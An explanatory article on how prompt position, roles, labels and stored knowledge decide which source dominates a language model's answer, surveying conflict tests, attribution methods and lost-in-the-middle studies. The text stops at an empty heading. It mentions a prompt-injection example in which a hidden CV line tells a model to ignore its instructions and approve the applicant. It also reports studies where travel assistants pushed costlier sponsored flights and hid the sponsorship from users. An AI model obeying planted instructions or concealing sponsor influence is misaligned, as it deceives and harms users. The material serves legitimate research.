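# How prompt position and weighting determine which source dominates a language model's answer

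## What does a language model receive when it answers a question?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies train these models on very large amounts of text, then on example conversations, and sell them as chat assistants, search tools and agents that carry out tasks. The text a model continues is called its prompt, and the person asking the question usually writes only a small part of it.

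The operator, the company that runs the product, writes a system message that sets rules in advance, such as a tone of voice or a list of subjects to avoid. The user then types the user message. The product's software may add retrieved documents, which a search step has fetched as evidence, and tool output, which is text, such as a web page or an email, returned by a program the model has called. Each of these is a source, meaning that it can supply an answer. When sources disagree, the answer tends to follow one of them over the others, and a user who sees only the answer often can't tell which.

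### From messages to one sequence

Before any of this reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. In the encoding OpenAI (2025) documented for its gpt-oss models, "2 + 2 = 4" becomes 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19.

A chat template turns a list of messages into a single sequence of tokens. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), which the template writes into the sequence using special marker tokens. For gpt-oss, token 200006 opens a message, the role name follows, token 200008 separates this heading from the content, and token 200007 closes the message. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* stresses that the conversation is still a sequence of tokens, which the model continues like any other. The template therefore usually ends with the markers that open the assistant's turn. Without them,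 the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

The markers work only because they appeared in the model's training data. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were built from the same base model but mark the user's words with different tokens. Either model performs drastically worse when given the wrong markers.

Companies also sort text into roles differently. OpenAI's format puts the operator's instructions under a role named "developer", keeps "system" for things like the current date, and gives tool output its own role. Anthropic has developers return tool results inside a new user message. When an operator supplies tools, Anthropic's software combines the tool definitions and the operator's text into a single system prompt. The layout shown in Anthropic's *Define tools* puts the operator's text after the definitions, so one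 line of policy may come after several pages of tool descriptions.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step puts documents into the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. Hugging Face's *Expanding Chat Templates with Tools and Documents* recommends passing the documents in a separate field, each with a title and a text, but warns that many templates ignore this field. With such a template, the documents reach the model only if the developer pastes them into the system or user message, and they then take on that message's role.

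Nothing within a single message marks who wrote which part unless someone adds a marker. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) asked 20 models to edit pasted text, such as a paragraph or a piece of code, with a casual remark from the user typed below it. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited text, at rates from 7.7% (Llama-3.1-8B) to 66.7% (OLMo-2-32B). In one case, a model reworded "I barely slept last night" and included it in a revised technical question. Adding an extra blank line above the remark did not significantly improve any model's results. Explicit boundary markers around the pasted text helped 19 of the 20 models, though GPT-5.6-sol still merged the remark in 11.7% of cases, down from 32.0%.

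### How the parts mix, and the source that is not in the prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network whose central operation is attention. The network holds a vector, a list of numbers, for every position in the sequence, and revises these vectors layer by layer. To revise the vector at the last position, from which it will predict the next token, it computes a weighted sum over the positions so far:

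$$\tilde{h} = \sum_j \alpha_j W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\alpha_j$ is the attention weight on position $j$. The weights add up to one, so when some text gains weight, other text loses it. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) split this sum into contributions from trusted and untrusted text. The same split works for a system message, two documents and a question, each of which adds its own term to the total. A model computes many such sums in every layer, and other operations follow each one, so no single weight determines the answer.

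Stored knowledge, meaning what the model can answer from its trained parameters with no documents in the prompt, competes with all of this from outside the sequence. It goes stale, because training stops at some date, and it seldom covers an organisation's private files. Those are two of the main reasons for adding retrieval. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the two ways of answering as probabilities. Without documents, the chance of answer $a$ to question $q$ is $P(a \mid q)$, which depends on the parameters alone. With a document collection $D$ it becomes

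$$P(a \mid q, D) = \sum_{d \in D} P(a \mid q, d)\, P_{\text{ret}}(d \mid q, D)$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the probability that the search step picks document $d$. In this formula the search step does the weighing: a document with twice the retrieval probability counts twice as much. Many products do something else. They paste several documents into one prompt and have the model write a single answer from the lot. The search step's ranking then survives, if at all, as the order in which the documents stand, and the model's own computation decides how much each of them counts.

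A model's stored answer doesn't consistently override the prompt or give way to it. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models often ignored supplied text that conflicted with what they had learned. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a finding by Cheng and colleagues about questions that models answer correctly from memory, such as who directed a famous film. When an unrelated passage was placed before the question, the correct answer disappeared in more than 60% of cases across six models. The findings are compatible because one concerns passages that contradict what the model learned and the other concerns passages irrelevant to the question. Together, they rule out the simple explanation that a model uses the prompt first and falls back on memory when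 the prompt contains nothing relevant.

### Facts and orders

Text in a prompt can supply a fact ("the fare is £89") or give an order ("recommend this airline"). Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, define an instruction as the smallest unit of natural-language command that influences the model's behaviour, and note that one message may contain several. Some sentences both supply a fact and give an order. "This airline sponsors our service" is grammatically a statement of fact, but an operator who puts it in a system message probably hopes the model will treat it as an order.

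Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A database accepts a query through one channel and the user's data through another, so it never executes the data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains that language models have no equivalent separation because they only predict the next token. The post's example is a recruitment tool that scores CVs. If an applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate, the model may treat that data as a command.

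Pant and colleagues attribute this to the first step of the computation, where the model replaces each token with a vector. A given word gets the same vector whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Role markers and position indicate who wrote the text, and a model can learn to use them. But except in architectures that process trusted and untrusted text through separate channels, which Pant and colleagues exempt, these signals are input to the same computation and cannot block other text from influencing the answer. Developers therefore train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, an intended order of authority among roles. This training makes obedience more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Control Illusion* that separating system from user messages did not reliably enforce priority in the six models they tested.

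### A travel assistant with a sponsor

An invented example puts the pieces together. Harbour Travel, its airlines and its fares are all fictional. The company's software searches a fare database and pastes two results into the user message, ahead of the question. The full prompt, in order, is:

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| System message | You are the booking assistant of Harbour Travel. Answer in one sentence. Corvane Air sponsors this service. Recommend Corvane Air to customers. |
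| Retrieved document 1 | Corvane Air, Edinburgh to Lisbon, 14 March, direct, £142. |
| Retrieved document 2 | Tessel Airways, Edinburgh to Lisbon, 14 March, direct, £89. |
| User's question | What is the cheapest flight from Edinburgh to Lisbon on 14 March? |

The chat template puts one pair of markers around the system message and another around everything below it, then adds the markers that open the assistant's turn. The sponsorship lines are a recommendation hint, which is text in the prompt that favours one option. Each source supports a different answer.

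| Source | Answer it would produce |
|---|---|
| System message | Corvane Air. |
| Retrieved documents | Two fares, £142 and £89, with no preference between them. |
| User's question | Whichever flight costs least, which on these documents is Tessel Airways at £89. |
| Stored knowledge | Petrel Jet, a budget airline that often had the lowest fares to Lisbon when the training text was written. |

"Tessel Airways, £89" requires both the question, which supplies the criterion, and the documents, which supply the fare. The main conflict in this prompt is therefore between those two sources and the hint, with the model's outdated memory less likely to determine the answer. A model can also answer the user's question and still name the sponsor, by replying that Tessel is cheapest at £89 and that the company's partner, Corvane, flies the same route for £142.

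### What it means for a source to dominate

A source dominates an answer if changing that source changes the answer but changing the competing sources does not. For example, if the assistant recommends Corvane, we can rewrite the system message to make Tessel the sponsor. We can then restore the original message and cut Tessel's fare in the document from £89 to £39. If the recommendation moves to Tessel after the first edit but stays with Corvane after the second, the system message dominates the documents.

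Sometimes neither source dominates. A model that recommends the sponsor only while the sponsor's fare is within £60 of the lowest will respond to edits to either source. The definition of dominance must also specify what counts as "the answer". In "Corvane Air, £142", the airline may come from the system message, but the price can only have come from the document and will change when the document's price does.

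The definition builds on *Did the Model Use That?*, in which Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measure the influence of a piece of information by removing it. They record the model's answer with the information present, then sample four answers without it, keeping everything else unchanged. The information counts as influential if the original answer matched it and at most one of the four does. If three or four still match, it counts as non-influential, because the model would have given that answer anyway. Dominance also involves comparing the information with competing sources. Both terms describe the model's behaviour, not what happens inside the network, so a document that only reinforces the answer the model would have given without it has no influence by this test.

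Zhou and colleagues show that a model can't be relied on to report which source it followed. When a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of eleven frontier models credited the suggestion only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of such cases, but also in 65% of the cases where the suggestion had made no difference.

Tests that edit the prompt also have a weakness, because models react to edits that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of a model's answers flipped. Paraphrasing a sentence instead flipped 14.1%. Editing the sponsor's name is therefore evidence of dominance only to the extent that it changes the answer more often than a harmless rewording would.

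### Position and weighting

Position and weighting determine which source dominates the answer. Position is where a text appears in the prompt, such as near the beginning or end, or before or after competing sources. Weighting covers everything else that affects a text's influence. Within the prompt, this includes the message's role, the wording ("you may mention" against "always recommend"), repetition, and any label that identifies the source or the type of text. Outside the prompt, it includes the training that taught the model how to treat roles and labels, and decoding, the rule that picks each token from the model's probabilities. A rule that always picks the most likely token favours the stronger source every time, whereas with random sampling the answer follows the weaker one on some runs. Weighting in this sense is broader than the attention weights in the formula above, which also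 depend on position.

In ordinary use, a message's role and its position usually vary together. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives the order of a prompt as tools, system, then messages, and most templates likewise put the system message before the conversation. If Harbour Travel's assistant follows the sponsorship lines, the cause could be their role, their early position or both. Moving the lines below the question wouldn't show which, because it would change both.

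Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) tested the effect of labels in *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*. They took 500 multiple-choice exam questions, of which GPT-5.5 answered 85.4% correctly, and put a sentence asserting a particular wrong option in front of each. They kept the sentence and its position fixed and changed only the label introducing it. GPT-5.5 gave the planted wrong answer 95.6% of the time when the label was "Instruction", 80.2% when it was "Reference", 72.4% with no label and 11.4% when it was "Example". Three other models also adopted the claim least under "Example", though the order of the remaining labels varied. Adoption also depended on the task, and fell to nearly zero on arithmetic word problems, where the model has to work out the answer and can't just copy an option.

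## How can we test which source an answer followed?

The label experiment by Zhu and colleagues was a conflict test, meaning an experiment in which two sources support different answers, so that the answer reveals which one the model followed. A common version sets a document against the model's stored knowledge and has five steps:

1. Ask the model each question with no documents in the prompt, and record its answer.
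2. Take a document that supports the correct answer and edit it to support a particular wrong one.
3. Ask again with the edited document in the prompt. Vary one factor, such as where the claim stands or which source the instructions favour, and hold everything else fixed.
4. Score whether each answer matches the correct answer, the planted one or neither.
5. Repeat with the unedited document, as a control in which the sources agree.

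Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran this test on fifteen systems in *RAG-Stress*. In their fictional example, the original passage gives Northbridge as the city where the Aster Institute began, and the edited copy changes only the city, to Southbridge. The planted answer is also a city, so it fits the question as well as the correct one. To vary position, the researchers put the sentence naming the city before, between or after two background sentences and left every other document where it was. If they had also changed the instructions, they could not have told which change affected the answers.

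A bad edit can invalidate the test. For example, if the edited passage still contains the correct answer, a model that gives that answer may have taken it from the passage. Six annotators therefore checked 1,000 edited passages for *RAG-Stress*, and 88.1% met all four criteria: the passage supported the planted answer, kept the relation the question asked about, read fluently and did not reveal the correct answer.

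The control rules out the possibility that the model would have given the planted answer anyway. In a side study of 500 questions, the researchers gave Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B both versions of each passage. On questions they had answered correctly without documents, the models gave the planted answer at most 0.3% of the time with the original passage and 50.5% to 64.5% of the time with the edited one.

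### Misleading rate

The misleading rate is the share of questions first answered correctly without documents on which the model then adopts the planted wrong answer. If $K$ is the set of questions the model answered correctly in step 1, then

$$\text{misleading rate} = \frac{\text{questions in } K \text{ on which the model adopts the planted answer}}{\text{questions in } K}$$

Suppose we ask a model 100 questions and it gets 80 right without documents. We then add the edited documents, and on 16 of those 80 it switches to the planted answer. The misleading rate is 16/80, or 20%. We exclude the other 20 questions because the model already got them wrong without documents. In *RAG-Stress*, an answer that names both the correct and the planted option doesn't count as a switch.

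Accuracy alone doesn't show which source a model followed. Here are three invented models, each tested on the same 100 questions with and without the edited document. For simplicity, we assume the document never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| Model | Right without documents | What happens to those answers | Accuracy with edited documents | Misleading rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 16 switch to the planted answer | 64% | 20% |
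| B | 64 | None change | 64% | 0% |
| C | 80 | 16 become "I'm not sure" | 64% | 0% |

Three models can all score 64% on accuracy for different reasons. Model A repeats errors from the documents, model B answers fewer questions correctly even without documents, and model C detects that something is wrong and declines to answer. Accuracy can also stay the same when documents introduce errors. If a model scores 80% without documents, and a company's real documents correct 16 of its errors but cause 16 new ones, it still scores 80%.

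A single correct answer in step 1 may be a lucky guess, especially on multiple-choice questions, so the misleading rate measures a change in behaviour, not the loss of something the model firmly knew. Each model also has its own set $K$. On 1,000 English medical exam questions in *RAG-Stress*, GPT-5.6 answered 912 correctly without documents and Llama-3-8B answered 583, so their misleading rates are based on different sets of questions, which are probably not equally hard. It is fairer to compare the models only on questions that both answered correctly without documents.

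Small samples also make estimates imprecise. With 16 switches out of 80, the 95% confidence interval for the switch rate runs from roughly 13% to 30%. Asking the same questions in every condition and comparing the answers question by question helps, but small tests still miss small effects. In one *RAG-Stress* check with 220 eligible questions, a five-point difference between two positions was still compatible with zero.

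### System authority delta

Conflicting instructions have no correct answer that can be recorded in advance, so the test needs a different baseline. Suppose a model follows the system message in 70% of conflicts with the user. This could be because the operator has more authority, because the system message comes first, or because the operator's instruction is easier to carry out.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses four conditions to separate these explanations. Its benchmark contains 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as "respond in JSON" (a structured data format) and "respond in plain prose".

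| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| A | JSON | The task |
| B | None | The task, plain prose |
| C | JSON | The task, plain prose |
| D | None | The task, JSON, plain prose |

Conditions A and B check that the model can follow each instruction when nothing opposes it. All eight models tested did so at least 94% of the time, so failures in condition C reflect the conflict and not a lack of ability. Condition D puts both instructions in the user message. The system authority delta is the difference between C and D:

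$$\text{system authority delta} = \text{compliance}_{\text{system message}} - \text{compliance}_{\text{both in user message}}$$

Both terms refer to the same instruction, which is in the system message in condition C and comes first in condition D. If a model follows it 70% of the time in C and 65% in D, the delta is 0.05, so nearly all of the compliance in C would have happened without a system message. The delta is negative if the model follows the instruction less often when it is in the system message. Across the eight models, the delta ranged from −0.29 to +0.45.

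C and D give the first instruction different roles but keep the two instructions in the same order. Balp-Straffon and colleagues also run every conflict both ways, with JSON in the system message and prose in the user message, then the reverse. A model that always writes prose, regardless of instructions, would seem to obey the system message every time if it were tested only with prose there. Averaged over both directions, its compliance is 0.50 in both C and D, so its delta is correctly zero.

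Short programs score the replies, for instance by checking whether the text is valid JSON. This avoids arguments about interpretation, but it limits the benchmark to instructions about format, wording and style. Whether models resolve conflicts over content or safety in the same way is an open question.

### Measures that need no conflict

A conflict test records only the model's final answer. If a document raised the probability of an answer from 5% to 45% but another answer remained more likely, the test would record no effect. The test also can't measure the effect of a document that agrees with what the model would have answered anyway. Researchers who can read the model's probabilities can measure both effects.

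The simplest method is to remove a source and see how far the probability of the original answer falls. For an answer $R$ and a source $s$, the log-probability drop is

$$\log p(R \mid \text{full prompt}) - \log p(R \mid \text{prompt without } s)$$

Suppose the Harbour Travel assistant answers "Tessel Airways" with probability 0.80. Removing the document that lists Tessel's fare lowers the probability to 0.10, a drop in log probability of log(0.80/0.10), or about 2.1. Removing the sponsorship lines instead raises it to 0.84, which gives a drop of about −0.05. The fare document therefore strongly supported the answer, while the sponsorship lines slightly reduced its probability.

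Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, look at all possible answers instead of one. Their persuasion score compares the model's probabilities for every answer $a$ with and without a context $c$, meaning a piece of text placed before the question $q$:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q) \log \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the text changes nothing. The susceptibility score averages the persuasion score over many contexts:

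$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\, \psi(c, q)$$

Persuasion is therefore a property of a text (for a given question), and susceptibility is a property of the question. The paper's motivating example is a context in which Harry hugs Voldemort, followed by a question about how friendly the two are. A model's training data contains a great deal about that pair, so one sentence should change its answer less than "Susie hugged Alia" would change its answer about Susie and Alia. In the model that Du and colleagues examined most closely, questions about familiar people and places did have lower susceptibility.

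The persuasion score measures how much a document changes the probabilities of the model's answers, but not which answer gains, so a large score doesn't show that the model followed the document. If two answers start at 50% each and a document moves them to 90% and 10%, the score is 0.9 log(1.8) + 0.1 log(0.2), or about 0.37. The score would be the same if the document moved them to 10% and 90%. Du and colleagues compared contexts whose answer the model adopted with contexts that left its answer unchanged. The adopted contexts had significantly higher scores in 59% of the topics for open questions, but in only 34% for yes-or-no questions.

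Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, fix this by choosing a target answer and measuring how much closer to it the text moves the model:

$$\text{targeted persuasion score} = W\big(p(\cdot \mid q), \sigma\big) - W\big(p(\cdot \mid c, q), \sigma\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ puts all the probability on the target, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another by shifting probability between answers. If all wrong answers count as equally wrong, the score is the change in the target's probability, so the two documents above would score +0.4 and −0.4. The researcher can also set some answers closer together than others, so that on a scale of film ratings, moving probability from 7 to 9 takes less work than moving it from 3 to 9.

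A targeted score can reveal effects that don't show up in a model's answers. Nguyen and colleagues gave four sizes of Qwen-2.5 nine positive film reviews and one negative review, and moved the negative review through all ten positions. The models' ratings showed no pattern, but the targeted score showed that the negative review had more influence in first or last place than in the middle.

The researchers approximated both scores by using the probability of an answer's first token in place of the whole answer's, so the scores can't distinguish answers that begin with the same token. The targeted score also needs a finite list of possible answers, so it suits ratings and multiple-choice questions better than essays.

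### Removing many sources at once

Removing one source at a time can mislead when sources repeat each other. If two documents list Tessel's fare, removing either one doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies the fare. Each document then gets a score of zero, although the answer depends on having one of them. The method is also slow, since testing every sentence in a 98-sentence prompt takes 98 extra runs.

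Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove random combinations instead. For each run they keep or drop every sentence with equal chance, and record the probability $p$ that the model assigns to its original answer. They then fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was present and 0 if it was absent. The weight $w_i$ is that sentence's score. In the case of the duplicated fare, some runs drop both documents and the answer's probability collapses, so both get positive weights. The fitting method, called lasso, pushes most weights to zero. This works because a typical statement depends on only a handful of sentences, and it lets the researchers fit the model for a 98-sentence prompt from 32 runs. The approximation breaks down where sentences interact strongly, so they also check whether the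 fitted weights correctly rank the effects of new random removals.

*ContextCite* identifies text that caused an answer, which is different from text that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and states something false, nothing in the prompt supports the statement, but removing the misread sentence will make the statement less likely. A document can also support an answer that the model would have given without it. The footnotes a chatbot adds to its answer are usually meant to show support, and are poor evidence of what the model used.

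Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation required. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of removing sources one at a time, partly by running a smaller model in place of the one under study. It finds that the scores become less faithful as the substitute model gets smaller.

### Gradients, blank-outs and attention

Deleting a source has a side effect that matters for questions about position: everything after it moves forward. If we delete a long document and the answer changes, the cause may be the missing text or the new position of what remains. Blank-out influence avoids this. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, set the input vector of a single token to zero, keep every other token in its place, and measure how much the model's score for its original next token changes. If $z_y$ is that score, $x$ the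 prompt and $x^{(-j)}$ the prompt with token $j$ blanked out, the influence of token $j$ is

$$b_j = \left| z_y(x) - z_y(x^{(-j)}) \right|$$

Gradient influence asks about a tiny change instead of a complete removal. It uses calculus to work out how fast the probability of the predicted token changes as token $j$'s input vector $e_j$ changes:

$$g_j = \left\| \nabla_{e_j} P(y \mid x) \right\|$$

One backward pass gives this value for every token at once, whereas blanking out takes a separate run per token. But if the model is almost certain of its answer, a tiny change to a word may barely move the probability, even though deleting the word would change the answer. Herasimchyk and colleagues averaged both measures over many prompts to see which positions had the most influence, and the results were similar. On a scale where 1 is the full length of the prompt, the two profiles differed by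 an average of 0.06 across ten models. Both measures give only the size of an effect, so neither distinguishes a token that supported the answer from one that opposed it.

Attention weights look like an easier option. The model computes them anyway, and they seem to show directly where it was "looking". They are a poor guide for several reasons, which follow from the formula for attention given earlier:

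- The weight $\alpha_j$ multiplies a vector, $W_V h_j$. A large weight on a vector close to zero contributes almost nothing.
- By the later layers, the vector at a position already contains information from other positions, so attention to a word isn't necessarily attention to that word's content.
- Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and much of the information therefore travels up the network without passing through that layer's attention.
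- Every layer has many attention heads, which are separate attention computations running side by side, and they do different jobs.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* how much attention heads can differ. They gave Phi-3.5-mini a report of an American football game and asked for the length of one player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put high weights on the three distances mentioned in the answer, while heads in layers 6 and 25 put high weights on seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful head's weights with the rest.

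Herasimchyk and colleagues measured how misleading attention can be as a guide to influence. An estimate that followed only the attention step from layer to layer put most of the influence on the beginning of the prompt, and its average distance from gradient influence was 0.62, on the same scale as before. When the researchers also accounted for the information that each layer passes on unchanged, the distance fell to 0.09. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, also reject raw attention weights as a measure of what contributes to the output, and use a gradient-based method.

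Attention does carry usable information once someone calibrates it. The method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, called AT2, gives each head its own coefficient $\theta$:

$$\text{score of source } s = \sum_{\text{heads } h} \theta_h \times (\text{attention from head } h \text{ to } s)$$

The method learns the coefficients once for each model, by removing random pieces of text from a set of training examples and finding which attention heads' weights predict the effects. It can then use the attention weights to predict how removing text would affect a new answer, without actually removing any. The results were about as reliable as those of methods that remove text afresh for every answer, and took much less computation.

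### When the scoring goes wrong

A well-designed test can still give a badly wrong number if the software misreads the answers. This happened when Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tried to replicate a study by Wu and colleagues. In that study, a system message nudged travel assistants towards sponsored flights that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and a second language model, called a judge, labelled each reply. The replicators worked from the published description, and three faults distorted their first results without producing any error message.

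| What went wrong | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| The judge had a limit of 64 tokens and spent them all on hidden reasoning, so it returned no label. The software recorded every reply as "unclear". | The rate of sponsored recommendations read 4.7% instead of about 65%. |
| Some models' replies arrived in a field meant for reasoning, and the software saved the empty answer field. | The judge never saw those replies, which lowered the measured rate at which models brought up the sponsor. |
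| The judge received the model's private reasoning along with its reply. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system message, and the judge took this as telling the user. | The rate at which models concealed the sponsorship read 3% instead of about 96%. |

The token limit alone would have wrongly suggested that models mostly ignore sponsors, while the leaked reasoning would have made it seem that they nearly always disclose them. Testing the judge on a few replies with known labels would probably have revealed the token limit problem, because the judge would have marked an obvious sponsored recommendation "unclear".

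Even with a working judge, the measured rate can depend on which model does the judging. Maier and colleagues had three judges label the same 1,000 replies, and the rate of sponsored recommendations was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o-mini. Comparisons were less sensitive to the choice of judge. When the user's message included a request that worked against the sponsorship, the average rates under the three judges were within 4.8 points of each other. A difference between two conditions scored by the same judge is therefore more reliable evidence than either rate alone.

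Replacing the judge with a simple program removes that disagreement but introduces other errors. For two of their experiments, Maier and colleagues searched the replies for brand names, a method that counts "I would not recommend Chegg" as a promotion. They checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2%, though 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low. Balp-Straffon and colleagues altered a model's internal activations to make it obey the system message. Under one setting, their checking program reported 27.6% compliance, but 98.3% of the replies were the same text repeated over and over. They had to add a separate check that a reply was coherent before counting it as compliant.

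## Does a document's place in the prompt change whether it is used?

It can, though the size of the effect ranges from nothing to nearly all of a model's accuracy. An experiment by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, made the question prominent. They gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the rest were the most relevant passages a search system could find that did not contain it. They varied the position of the passage with the answer and counted a reply as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in the reply.

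This was not a conflict test, because nobody planted a wrong answer. A model that missed the passage had to fall back on stored knowledge or on something in the other passages. The results with 20 passages were:

| Model | No documents | Answer in 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 35.0% | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
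| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 53.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.7% | 56.3% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo was most accurate when the document containing the answer came first. Its accuracy fell when that document was in the middle and partly recovered when it was at the end, a pattern called the lost-in-the-middle effect. When the answer was in the tenth of 20 documents, the model did slightly worse than with no documents at all. The other models showed this pattern less clearly. LongChat-13B was mostly more accurate when the answer was near the beginning, and the accuracy of Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct varied by less than five points across positions.

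Liu and colleagues tested several simple explanations for the U-shaped curve. It became only slightly flatter when they shuffled the other passages and told the models that the order was random. This suggests that the curve wasn't just a habit learned from search results, which usually put the most relevant passages first. The curve also remained when they replaced the distracting passages with random ones, which are much easier to rule out. The base version of MPT-30B had a similar curve, so training on instructions wasn't responsible either. Size did matter in the Llama-2 family, where the 7B model favoured only the end, while the 13B and 70B models favoured both ends.

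"Lost in the Middle" also includes a test with almost no natural language, in which the model is given one random string and must find the string paired with it in a list of up to 300 pairs. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the long-input version of GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% accuracy at its worst position. Putting the given string both before and after the list brought every model close to 100%. Putting the question both before and after the documents barely changed the results in the document test, so a change that helps a model find an exact match doesn't necessarily help it use a passage.

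All of these models are now obsolete. Later experiments suggest that the size of the effect depends on the model, the length of the prompt, how closely the surrounding text resembles the relevant text, and the quality of the search results.

### Surrounding text that resembles the task

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, varied position, length and surrounding text separately. They put a school maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a prompt of about 8,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. They filled the remaining space with other maths problems with worked solutions, other maths problems without answers, or unrelated prose from Wikipedia and the news. They tested nine models on 50 problems per condition.

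The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the problem moved from the end to the middle of a 64K prompt. The researchers reported results with unrelated prose only for the five older models.

| Model | Solved problems | Unanswered problems | Unrelated prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | | |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | −94 | −88 | −32 |
| MiMo-v2-Flash | −88 | −94 | +2 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | −34 | −48 | −14 |
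| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | −22 | −2 |
| Kimi k2.5 | −6 | −36 | −2 |
| *Newer models* | | | |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −54 | |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −50 | |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −18 | |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −34 | |

Every model solved at least 82% of the problems when the problem came at the end of the prompt. MiMo-v2-Flash fell from 96% to 8% when the problem was in the middle, surrounded by solved problems, but it solved all 50 when the surrounding text was unrelated prose. Placement in the middle of a long prompt therefore hurt this model only when the surrounding text resembled the problem. Qwen 2.5-7B was the exception, losing about 30 percentage points even in unrelated prose.

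All four newer models did worse in the middle among unanswered problems, by 16 to 56 points at every length. Among solved problems, three of the four stayed within six points of their end accuracy, so testing only that condition might make the weakness look fixed.

Losses were often larger in longer prompts, but not consistently. Among solved problems, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8K, 24 at 32K and 88 at 64K. Among unanswered ones, it lost 76, 20 and 94 points at the same lengths. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss was largest in the shortest prompt.

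In many cases, the model had apparently answered the wrong question. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers in the middle condition matched the correct answer to one of the surrounding problems, against 22% in the end condition. When Qwen 2.5-7B failed in an 8K prompt of solved problems, its answer always matched the answer to the last of those problems. Some matches are coincidence, because the answers are often small whole numbers and a longer prompt contains more of them. Coincidence probably accounts for most of the 22%, but it can't easily explain a rate more than three times as high. Models also made other kinds of errors. For GLM-4.7-FlashX at 64K, only 55% of the wrong answers in prompts of solved problems matched a surrounding answer.

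Zhang and colleagues also included the problem twice, using 8K prompts and the filler that hurt each model most. With one copy in the middle and one at the end, all nine models scored within four points of their accuracy with a single copy at the end. Two copies in the middle helped some models much more than others. Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92% and MiMo-v2-Flash from 22% to 70%, but Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4%.

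The copy at the end is weaker evidence than it looks because it recreates the condition in which the models already did well. The result mainly shows that an extra copy in the middle does no harm. At 64K, two of the four retested models scored 10 and 12 points lower with both copies than with only the one at the end, though with 50 problems, gaps that large could be due to chance.

Small samples limit the rest of the study too. The margin of error on a single accuracy figure is up to 14 points. When questions were placed in the middle of unanswered problems, DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy was 76% in one run and 90% in a second run with a different random sample. On science questions in 8K prompts, all nine models did worse in the middle, by 6 to 40 points, but only Qwen's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The collapses of 80 points or more are far too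 large to be sampling error.

Liu and colleagues moved the evidence and kept the question at the end, while Zhang and colleagues moved the question. A prompt that ends with somebody else's unanswered question gives the model an obvious alternative to answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of distraction may partly explain their "positional sensitivity". Their results apply most directly to a user who types a request and then pastes several pages of similar requests below it. They are weaker evidence about whether a model will overlook the eleventh of twenty documents.

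### Different models, different curves

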